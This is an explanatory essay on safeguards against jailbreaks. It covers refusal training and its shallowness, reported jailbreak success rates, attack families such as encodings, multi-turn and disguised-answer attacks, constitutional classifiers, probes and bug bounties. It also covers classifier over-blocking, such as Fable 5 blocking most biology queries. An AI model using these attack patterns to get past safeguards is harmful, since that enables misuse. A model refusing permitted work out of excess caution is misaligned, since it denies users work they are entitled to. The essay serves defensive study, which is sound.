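| A break does not copy cheaply | Partly. A universal jailbreak can spread as text, but the developer can block it | No. One person can post an altered copy for everyone |
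| Lawful users have little reason to break it | Depends on how often it blocks harmless work | Often no, because some users remove refusals for convenience and share the result |

A hosted model meets the first two conditions better than the Xbox One did, because Microsoft had to put the console's processor in customers' homes. An open-weight model is worse off than the original Xbox, because early Xbox owners at least needed a soldering iron and Microsoft could improve the hardware in later batches.

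The last condition is harder to meet for a model than for a console. Developer mode works because Microsoft can let hobbyists run their own programs and still protect its games. With a model, a security researcher looking for a software flaw may want the same answer a criminal wants. The model's developer can't give that answer to everyone who has a good use for it without also giving it to the criminal, unless it can tell them apart.

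### Where the comparison fails

A console checks whether a program's signature exactly matches the program. The result doesn't depend on what the program is for, and a nearly correct signature fails just as a random one does. Successful attackers usually find a mistake in the equipment or software around the check, such as a leaked key or a way to skip the check.

A safeguard on a model has to classify requests by their meaning. The same question about a toxin might come from a nurse or a poisoner, and people can ask it in hundreds of ways and in many languages. No private key marks a request as harmless, so developers must accept that the safeguard will block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones. A working console, by contrast, doesn't reject a genuine game for looking a little like a pirated one.

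A quick repair of a model can be less complete than a quick repair of a phone. When Apple corrects a faulty line of code, the attack that used it stops working on updated phones. When a developer trains a classifier to recognise one jailbreak, the classifier may still miss a reworded version.

In another respect, hosted models are easier to protect than consoles. Gaasedelen could restart an Xbox One millions of times in private, and Microsoft had no way of knowing. Someone attacking a hosted model has to send every attempt to the developer, which can study the attempts and close the account before one succeeds.

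Hardware protection might still help with the parts of the problem that can be specified exactly. A chip could check signatures to confirm that a data centre is running the approved model with its classifier attached, and encryption could make stolen weights harder to use. Neither would help the classifier distinguish a nurse asking about a toxin from someone who wants to poison people with it.

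## Refusal training

Most developers start by training the model itself to refuse malicious users and help legitimate ones, though it is hard to tell a poisoner from a nurse. Refusal training usually adds little to the cost of each answer because it doesn't need a second system to check requests. The refusal behavior is also stored in the weights, so a downloaded copy of an open-weight model includes it, at least until someone removes it.

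### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on requests paired with good answers, both written by people. The good answer to a harmful request is a refusal. A model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make each token of the written answer more probable, given the request and the tokens before it.

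People can judge answers faster than they can write them, so developers also collect ratings. The model writes several answers to a request, and people choose between them. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and then trains the first model to write answers that score well. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A common version looks for weights that make the following as large as possible on average:

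r(x, y) − β · D

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to request x, D measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from their values before this stage, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. The second term stops the model from producing odd text that scores well. It also limits how much safety training can change the model.

An AI system can do the rating instead, usually by comparing answers with written principles. Either way, the model being trained is never shown the rules, as OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) points out. It has to infer from many examples which requests to refuse.

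OpenAI's newer method directly teaches the rules to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives the model requests along with the relevant parts of its safety policy. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer to each request, so people don't have to write any answers by hand. A grading model, which also has the policy, picks out the good responses. OpenAI deletes the policy from these examples and fine-tunes the model on what is left, so the model learns to recall the policy and reason about it without being given it. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the grading model rewards answers that follow the policy.

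Others have copied the approach. *STAR-1* (2025) describes an open version that started with 41,000 harmful requests and a written policy for each of eight kinds of harm, and ended with about 1,000 training examples.

With GPT-5, OpenAI also changed what its training rewards. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that a model trained either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's intent, does badly when the user hides that intent. Many questions in biology and computer security also have a safe general answer and a dangerous detailed one. Safe-completion training rewards the model for being as helpful as it can while keeping the answer itself safe. A nurse and a poisoner might both learn how to recognise poisoning, but not how to make the toxin. A researcher with a good reason to want the details still has to get them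 elsewhere. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 handled such questions more safely than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and that its remaining failures were less severe.

### Competing aims and gaps in the training

Early refusal training was easy to get around. The best-known explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and proposed two causes.

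One is that training rewards the model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and being safe, and these goals can conflict. Someone can word a request so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing something very improbable, and the model then sometimes gives the unsafe answer. The penalty in the formula above builds this trade-off into safety training, so Wei and colleagues didn't expect making models larger to fix it.

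The other cause is that safety training covers far fewer situations than pre-training does. A model may have learned from web pages to read an obscure encoding without seeing a refusal of a request written in it. GPT-3.5 mostly failed to understand requests in one such encoding, so it gave almost no harmful answers to them. GPT-4 understood them and sometimes complied, so the more capable model had a weakness the older one lacked.

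Wei and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks on GPT-4 and Claude, using 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. For every request, at least one jailbreak worked on each model. On 317 new requests, at least one of the three best jailbreaks worked 96% of the time against GPT-4 and 99% against Claude.

Those models are now outdated, and later training has closed some of the gaps. OpenAI published an example in which its reasoning model o1 decodes a disguised request, identifies it as a trick, and refuses. But developers still have to choose what safety training covers, and models keep gaining abilities that nobody thought to include.

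### Refusals in the first few words

Jain and colleagues' letter-counting models had typically learned only a thin wrapper. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training is similarly shallow, mainly changing the first few tokens of a model's answer.

They compared the original and safety-trained versions of two small open-weight models, Llama 2 and Gemma. They took harmful requests with harmful answers already written, and went through each answer token by token. At each position they measured the divergence between the two versions' predictions for the next token:

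D = Σ P(w) · log [P(w) / Q(w)]

P(w) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives token w, Q(w) is the probability that the original model gives it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero wherever training has changed nothing. D was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so safety training had mainly changed how the models began their answers.

Whether a model refused depended heavily on how its answer began. The safety-trained Llama 2 opened with one of two stock refusals in 96% of cases. The original Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with a short apology and refusal, that fell to 2.1%, because text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to help. The safety-trained models' chance of giving a harmful answer rose from near zero to over half once such an answer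 was already under way.

Ordinary training methods make this shortcut easy to learn. People don't naturally write training examples in which somebody starts to help with a crime and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the start of a harmful answer, so it gets almost no practice at stopping partway through one. The shallowness of refusals may also help explain why a little fine-tuning can remove them.

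Later methods affect more of the answer. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, which made it more robust to several common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduced safety training in stages and measured how strongly it suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, the suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with a standard method, averaged over three models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes reasoning-based training as deep, but attributes some remaining unsafe behaviour to the base model.

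Further improvement may be possible. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that as a harmful answer gets longer, the model's internal state shows more clearly that it is harmful, even when the model keeps writing it. These methods give the model more chances to stop, but they don't remove what it knows.

### Older and newer models compared

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) systematically compares how well ten models released between 2023 and 2025 resist jailbreaks. It tests 13 jailbreak methods from seven families, using 200 harmful goals from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The table shows the results for four of the models, averaged within each family of methods.

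| Kind of attack | GPT-3.5 (2023) | o1-mini (2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Qwen3-235B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search using the model's own probabilities | 95% | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| Small alterations to the text | 52% | 2% | 16% | 42% |
| Requests written and refined by another AI | 54% | 18% | 16% | 76% |
| Persuasion, or disguise as a harmless task | 55% | 29% | 34% | 68% |
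| Conversations over several turns | 70% | 53% | 36% | 65% |
| Unusual languages or encodings | 39% | 1% | 30% | 39% |
| Variations on ready-made templates | 93% | 9% | 1% | 56% |
| Average of all 13 methods | 59% | 17% | 23% | 62% |

A model's robustness seems to depend more on what its developer did than on when it was released. Xu and colleagues describe a large gap between models from before 2025 and later ones, and the best models did improve enormously. But the most robust model on average, o1-mini, came out in 2024, while Qwen3-235B came out in 2025 and did slightly worse than GPT-3.5. Across all ten models, the average attack success rate was about 50% for those released before 2025 and 36% for those released in 2025, a much smaller difference than the one between o1-mini and Qwen3-235B.

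The strongest models still had serious weaknesses. A method that hides a harmful request inside a harmless-looking task worked 68.5% of the time on o1-mini and 79.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Attacks spread over several turns also worked well. Xu and colleagues point out that most safety training data consists of short, single exchanges, which is the same kind of gap that Wei and colleagues described in 2023.

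HarmBench came out in early 2024, so newer models might have done well because their developers trained on it. To check, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two older models on the benchmark. Jailbreaks still succeeded against them 32.1% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the best newer models, so exposure to the benchmark probably explains only part of the improvement. The newer models also kept most of their advantage on a new set of harmful goals the researchers wrote, though the success rate of the multi-turn attack on o1-mini rose from 53% to 76%.

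Refusal training's contribution is harder to determine. Xu and colleagues list additional guardrails for both o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and an outside tester can't easily separate the effects of those guardrails from the model's own refusals. All ten models are also well behind current ones.

A jailbreak's success rate can also depend on details unrelated to safety. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the jailbreaks fixed and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model gets before a conversation starts. Giving the model an ordinary personality raised one jailbreak's success rate from 2% to 58%. In another case, the rate fell from 54% to as low as 2%. The researchers tested seven older open-weight models, and success rates may vary less on newer ones, but a published rate may not apply to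 a product that uses its own system prompt.

### Why patching known jailbreaks is not enough

When a jailbreak becomes public, a developer can train the next version of the model to refuse it, but not every developer does. In May 2026 the research group FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but that three simple jailbreaks succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every area.

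One of the three was a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked every time on the new model without any changes. Struppek and colleagues estimated that it took about 15 minutes of effort, and that the other two took 45 and 150 minutes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

Fortune (2025) reported in February that DeepSeek's earlier R1 model had failed to block any of 50 common jailbreak prompts in a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro against at least the public jailbreak before releasing it. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that two leading hosted models from other developers held up against its attacks, though hosted models can have safeguards besides refusal training.

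Patching that one jailbreak would have helped, but probably not for long. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 specifically to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play jailbreak that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed, including some that worked on GPT-4. Other kinds of jailbreak still worked. Claude also refused a harmless request placed in one of the role-play prompts, which suggests it had partly learned to recognise the style of the prompt instead of the harm in the request.

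Attackers can also combine techniques. In tests on GPT-4 by Wei and colleagues, three simple techniques worked on 22%, 25% and 34% of requests when used separately, and on 56% when combined. A longer combination worked on 94%. If an attacker has twenty techniques and can use or leave out each one, there are more than a million combinations. A developer can't train a model on all of them, so it has to hope that the model generalizes from the ones used in training.

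Refusal training can make a model easier to jailbreak. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes an attempt to protect small models by fine-tuning them on a larger model's refusals. Multilingual jailbreaks then succeeded more often on every small model, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Removing borderline refusals from the training data reduced this increase and in some cases reversed it.

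### Whether reasoning generalises better

The main counterargument is that a model trained to reason about why it should refuse doesn't need to have seen each jailbreak before. OpenAI reports that deliberative alignment generalises strongly to unfamiliar situations, and that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless questions. The second result matters because a model can resist more jailbreaks just by refusing more of everything. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* also found that models trained to reason from safety guidelines handled new kinds of attack considerably better than models given ordinary refusal training. o1-mini's low average in Xu and colleagues' comparison is consistent with this too.

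Some evidence counts against the obvious explanation, that reasoning about the request changes the model's decision. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four fairly small open-weight reasoning models. They could predict whether a model would finally refuse from its internal state at the first token of its reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% (guessing would give 50%).

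They then kept the first fifth of the model's reasoning and generated several final answers from it. If a share q of those answers are refusals, 4q(1 − q) is 0 when the answers all agree and 1 when they split evenly. It averaged below 0.2, which is about the value when 95% of the answers agree. The models often appeared to change direction after that point, but about 74% of these apparent changes came when the outcome was practically settled.

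Ri and colleagues also compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off. The usual outcome was the same either way for between 70% and 97% of requests, and no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Several training methods meant to encourage careful thought mostly made the models refuse more.

An early decision can still be a good one, as Ri and colleagues acknowledge, since many requests are plainly harmful or plainly fine. Their results are also compatible with OpenAI's. Practice at reasoning about a policy could change the weights so that the model recognises more kinds of harmful request straight away, even if the reasoning it then writes rarely changes the outcome. In that case the benefit comes from the safety training, and good reasoning alone wouldn't provide it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reasons well, but once jailbroken it used that ability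 to give more detailed harmful answers.

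## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

With refusal training alone, the only safeguard is the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. A classifier can block an answer that the model would have given, so a jailbreak has to get past both the model and the classifier. The developer can also retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

### From request to answer

Suppose someone asks a hosted model how to purify a certain chemical. An input classifier first scores how likely the request is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold, the model doesn't answer. Otherwise, the model starts writing, and an output classifier scores the answer as it grows. If that score exceeds its own threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The user may already have read the first few lines, because chat products show text as the model produces it.

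The developer also has to choose what the user gets in place of a blocked answer, which can be an error message, a stock refusal or an answer from a weaker model. Fable 5 passes the request to a weaker model and tells the user it has done so. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was a far better experience than a refusal. Harmless users whose requests are blocked still get an answer, though a somewhat worse one, and attackers get only what the weaker model can do.

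The weaker substitute model still needs its own safeguards. The developer paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that in Anthropic's attack tests of the later Fable 5.1, every successful break happened on the substitute model.

### Training a classifier from written rules

A classifier learns from labelled examples, but real requests for help with chemical weapons are scarce. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic creates its own examples. It starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that define which kinds of content are allowed. The constitution for chemical weapons allows explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them or scaling up their production.

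A model without safety training then writes requests that cover every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Anthropic adds a large pool of harmless questions collected from contractors, then fine-tunes a language model on the mixture. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate a new set of examples.

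The output classifier has a harder task, because it has to judge an unfinished answer. At each token it predicts whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. Since one high score is enough to stop the answer, the number that matters after *t* tokens is the highest score so far:

score(t) = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

Here p₁ is the classifier's estimate after the first token, and so on. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gives the classifier 1,000 chances to raise a false alarm. Training starts by treating each token's estimate separately and gradually moves to this running maximum, which Sharma and colleagues found worked better.

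### Two tests in 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to a two-month bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, and 183 of them actively took part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400.

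None of the 113 reports succeeded in getting answers to all ten questions, though nine got answers to more than six. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Under a stricter test that required similar detail to that model's, the best participant got answers to six questions across all their reports combined. Many of the more successful reports exploited the grading, for instance by drawing out very long answers that happened to mention enough of the right terms.

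One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The cause was a programming error in the software around the classifier, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then built a cheaper version with more detailed rules about what to allow. In automated tests of that version's chemical-weapons classifiers, jailbreaks succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% when the same model had only its refusal training. The new version raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. When Anthropic applied the improved method to the prototype's broader subject matter, the resulting classifiers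 refused about 1.74% of traffic.

To compare the classifiers with refusal training, Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the bug bounty attacks against models with different safeguards. About 16% worked on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with refusal training, so refusal training contributed very little against these attacks. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Participants had designed the attacks to get past classifiers, often by changing what the question meant, which probably explains why so few worked even on the unprotected model.

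In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public test with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it over a week. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak. A second jailbreak was borderline because it needed parts of the answer fed into it. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

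That week was in some ways easier for attackers than real life. They learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was good enough, which a would-be poisoner could learn only in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could normally have retrained them or investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them. But a real attacker wouldn't have to stop after seven days.

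Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the bug bounty counted only universal jailbreaks. He considers a jailbreak that answers some of the questions a concerning gap too. Sharma and colleagues quantify the argument that universal jailbreaks matter most when harm takes many steps. They assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on the best participant's six out of ten. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all *n* steps is 0.6ⁿ, which is 0.6% for ten steps and about 0.004% for twenty.

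The steps are unlikely to be independent, though, and the attacker may not need the model for all of them. The number of successful reports ranged from four for the hardest of the ten questions to over 30 for the easiest. If a textbook covers most of a project and the attacker needs the model only for two difficult steps, a partial jailbreak that covers those two is as useful to the attacker as a universal one. Sharma and colleagues call their calculation illustrative.

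### Reading the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing found in the 2025 design. Some attacks scattered pieces of a harmful request across harmless-looking text. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the request, which the output classifier had not. These disguises also made the model less capable. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74% to 32% and 49%. The difference between those two scores suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability less.

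Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which first checks the request by itself, then checks each new piece of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. A strange answer is easier to interpret alongside the instruction that prompted it. Red-teamers found about half as many serious breaks per query, but the safeguard used 50% more computing power because a larger model now had to process every answer.

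To reduce the cost, Anthropic put a cheaper classifier in front of the expensive one. The cheaper classifier screens everything and passes on anything suspicious. Only the expensive one can block, so the first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone. In the first version, the cheaper classifier cost about a third as much to run as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The total was therefore roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the expensive classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for about 77% of that total.

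An obvious next step was to make the first stage almost free, which Anthropic did by using the main model's own calculations. As a model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

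Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights learned in training, *b* a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for a mid-sized open-weight model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

Two adjustments in training made a large difference. The first averages the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't end an answer. The second gives more weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. A harmful answer and a harmless one may share the same opening, and ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout that opening. The weighting lets the probe score the opening as harmless and react when the answer turns harmful.

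The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the final system combines them. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the classifier. The system then scores that traffic by adding 55% of the probe's raw score to 45% of the classifier's. Because the first stage now uses almost no compute, the total falls from about 0.43 to 0.055, close to the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues measured. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at roughly 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4.

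Anthropic says a probe can detect things that a separate classifier misses because an attacker can manipulate a model's final output more easily than its internal representations. This fits what *Any-Depth Alignment* found about models' internal states during harmful answers. However, the comparison between probes and classifiers used about 7,000 saved exchanges from people who weren't trying to fool a probe. The probe was also more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific questions.

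Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs with paid red-teamers, who could earn up to $25,000 or $35,000. The researchers counted a break as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, a standard that partly answers Willison's objection.

| Design | Red-teaming queries | High-risk breaks | Breaks per million queries | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
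|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Four of the 13 breaks in the first design got answers to all eight questions, and took an average of 27 hours to find. The exchange classifier had one such break, which took 100 hours to find. The paid red-teamers found none in the last two designs, although they spent about 1,736 hours on the final one. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty programme's results therefore depended on who the testers were as well as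 how strong the design was.

The saving in computing cost is clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain, because one break is a very small number. If the final design had really been as easy to break per query as the first, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 breaks on average, and the chance of seeing one or none would have been about 12%. If it had been only as good as the third design, that chance would have been nearly a half. (Both figures treat queries as independent, which they aren't.)

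The size of the reduction in false positives also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as 87% lower than the original system's 0.38% from 2025. But it is only about a third lower than the 0.073% rate of Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design. The two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

### Rare hazards among millions of harmless requests

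The importance of a rate as low as 0.05% depends on how rare hazardous requests are. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are hazardous. A classifier that catches 95% of hazardous requests and has a false positive rate of 0.1% stops 95 of the 100. It also stops about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of the requests it stops are hazardous.

If *h* is the share of requests that are hazardous, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* its false positive rate, then the hazardous share of what it stops is:

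h · c / [h · c + (1 − h) · f]

When *h* is as low as one in 100,000, the result depends almost entirely on *f*. The next table varies only the false positives, with the same 100 hazardous requests and 95% catch rate.

| False positive rate | Harmless requests stopped | Hazardous share of everything stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (the 2025 prototype's refusal rate) | 4.4 million | 1 in 46,000 |
| 0.38% (the increase for the improved 2025 version) | 38,000 | 1 in 400 |
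| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.05% (the 2026 system) | 5,000 | 1 in 54 |
| 0.001% | 100 | About half |

A developer therefore can't treat one flag as evidence of bad intent. If it closed every flagged account in the 0.1% case, it would lock out about 105 harmless customers for each attacker, assuming each request came from a different person. This is a good reason to pass flagged requests to a weaker model, since a mistake then harms the customer much less.

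Repeated flags are better evidence of misuse than a single flag, but false positives tend to cluster. A toxicologist's questions all resemble one another, so the classifier is likely to flag many of them, whereas a harmless customer would almost never get three flags in a row if false positives were random. An account with dozens of flags could therefore belong to an attacker or to somebody doing their job.

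The 95% can also change, because it applies to a particular collection of attacks. An attacker who finds wording in the 5% that the classifier misses can reuse it. Lowering the classifier's threshold would catch more of these attempts but also block more harmless requests.

### The safety margin

As a precaution, Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. For cyberattacks, it sorts requests into four groups. It intends to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Professional testers also develop exploits. Anthropic considers low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, mostly acceptable, but still blocks a large fraction of them. The last group is benign work, such as debugging, which Anthropic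 blocks only by mistake, and it accepts those mistakes as part of the margin.

A margin helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a request for an exploit scores 0.9 for harmfulness, and rewording it lowers the score to 0.4. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would let the reworded request through, but one with a threshold of 0.2 would still block it. The stricter classifier would also block a harmless debugging question that scores 0.3. A jailbreak that lowers the score only a little will usually be minor, because it unlocks requests inside the margin.

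For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch. It initially said that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, which is consistent with a low rate per request. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier, about 4.9% of 50-request sessions would be affected.

This average doesn't show how unevenly the classifiers affected users. Somebody using Fable 5 to edit a novel might never have noticed them, while a biologist could hardly use the model for work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and useful research is often hard to tell from dangerous research. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic says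 the alternative to such broad blocking was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

On 7 August 2026, about two months after the launch, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now mostly go through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

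In June, after a reported bypass led the US government to briefly restrict the model, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic relaxed the screening in Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

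Part of that improvement came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, which Fable 5's classifiers often blocked. Fable 5.1 still passes requests for exploit development and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) to Opus models. The biology update also changed which requests were allowed, as well as making the classifier better at telling allowed requests from prohibited ones. Neither percentage therefore measures how much more accurate the classifiers became. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, which reports on the model's testing, says that the cyber classifiers still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

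Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again differ only in their safeguards, so comparing them gives a rough measure of how much the classifiers hinder people who aren't asking about cyberattacks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. When Fable's cyber classifiers intervened, Opus 4.8 did the task instead, which Anthropic says probably reduced Fable's score. paddo interprets the 5.1-point gap as the effect of cyber safeguards on tasks that have nothing to do with cyberattacks.

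Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests among AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The history of consoles suggests that frustrated customers may be a security problem as well as a commercial one.

The benefit of the larger margin is harder to measure. Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5's cyber classifiers produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief early test. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But Anthropic introduced better classifiers at the same time as the larger margin, so these results can't show how much the margin contributed. Anthropic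 still kept the split between Fable and Mythos in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### What mathematics rules out

Could a good enough classifier stop every harmful request and no harmless ones? Several papers argue that it couldn't, each with different assumptions.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) first considers filters that screen computer programs. Rice's theorem shows that if the behaviour of some programs, but not all, has a given property, no general method can correctly identify those programs in every case. If "harmful" is such a property, no filter can sort every program correctly. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. They cite antivirus software as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice.

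Their second result does apply to answers of limited length. Suppose that a model can follow any instruction for transforming its answer, that the user can reverse the transformation, and that the filter has no information about which transformation the user has in mind. Suppose also that a disguised harmful answer counts as harmful if the user can read it. Any harmless-looking text could then be a harmful text in disguise. A filter that examines only answers would have to block all of them to guarantee that no harmful one gets through, and the only consistent policies are to allow every answer or none.

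This is close to the weakness that Anthropic found in its output classifier two years later. The proof doesn't apply to an exchange classifier, which can read the instruction for the disguise as well as the result. Glukhov and colleagues reply that a request can contain a program, and that Rice's theorem again rules out a general method for working out what a program will do. A developer can avoid this problem by refusing any request that tries to set up a code, as Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to do. The classifier then also refuses some people who have harmless reasons for using a code, which is the same tradeoff as with the safety margin.

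Glukhov and colleagues' third argument is that people can split a harmful task into parts. If each piece of a harmful program has an ordinary use, someone could ask for the pieces in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. No filter that judges one conversation at a time can prevent this without also blocking the ordinary uses. The user has to know how the pieces fit together, or learn it from the model, so the method should help an expert more than a novice. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of security and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic started keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

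*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) considers filters that are weaker than the model they guard, as nearly all filters are. It assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that certain puzzles can't be solved without a given amount of computing. Under this assumption, a prompt could contain something that the model has enough computing power to decode but the filter doesn't, and the filter couldn't distinguish that prompt from a harmless one. The paper reports similar barriers to filtering answers. It concludes that a developer can't put all the intelligence in one system and all the judgement in another.

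That conclusion applies to filters that have access only to the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's probe does far less computing than the model, but the proof doesn't cover it because it reads the model's activations after the model has done the difficult work. This doesn't show that probes are secure, but it suggests there is a better reason than saving money to move from outside filters to internal signals.

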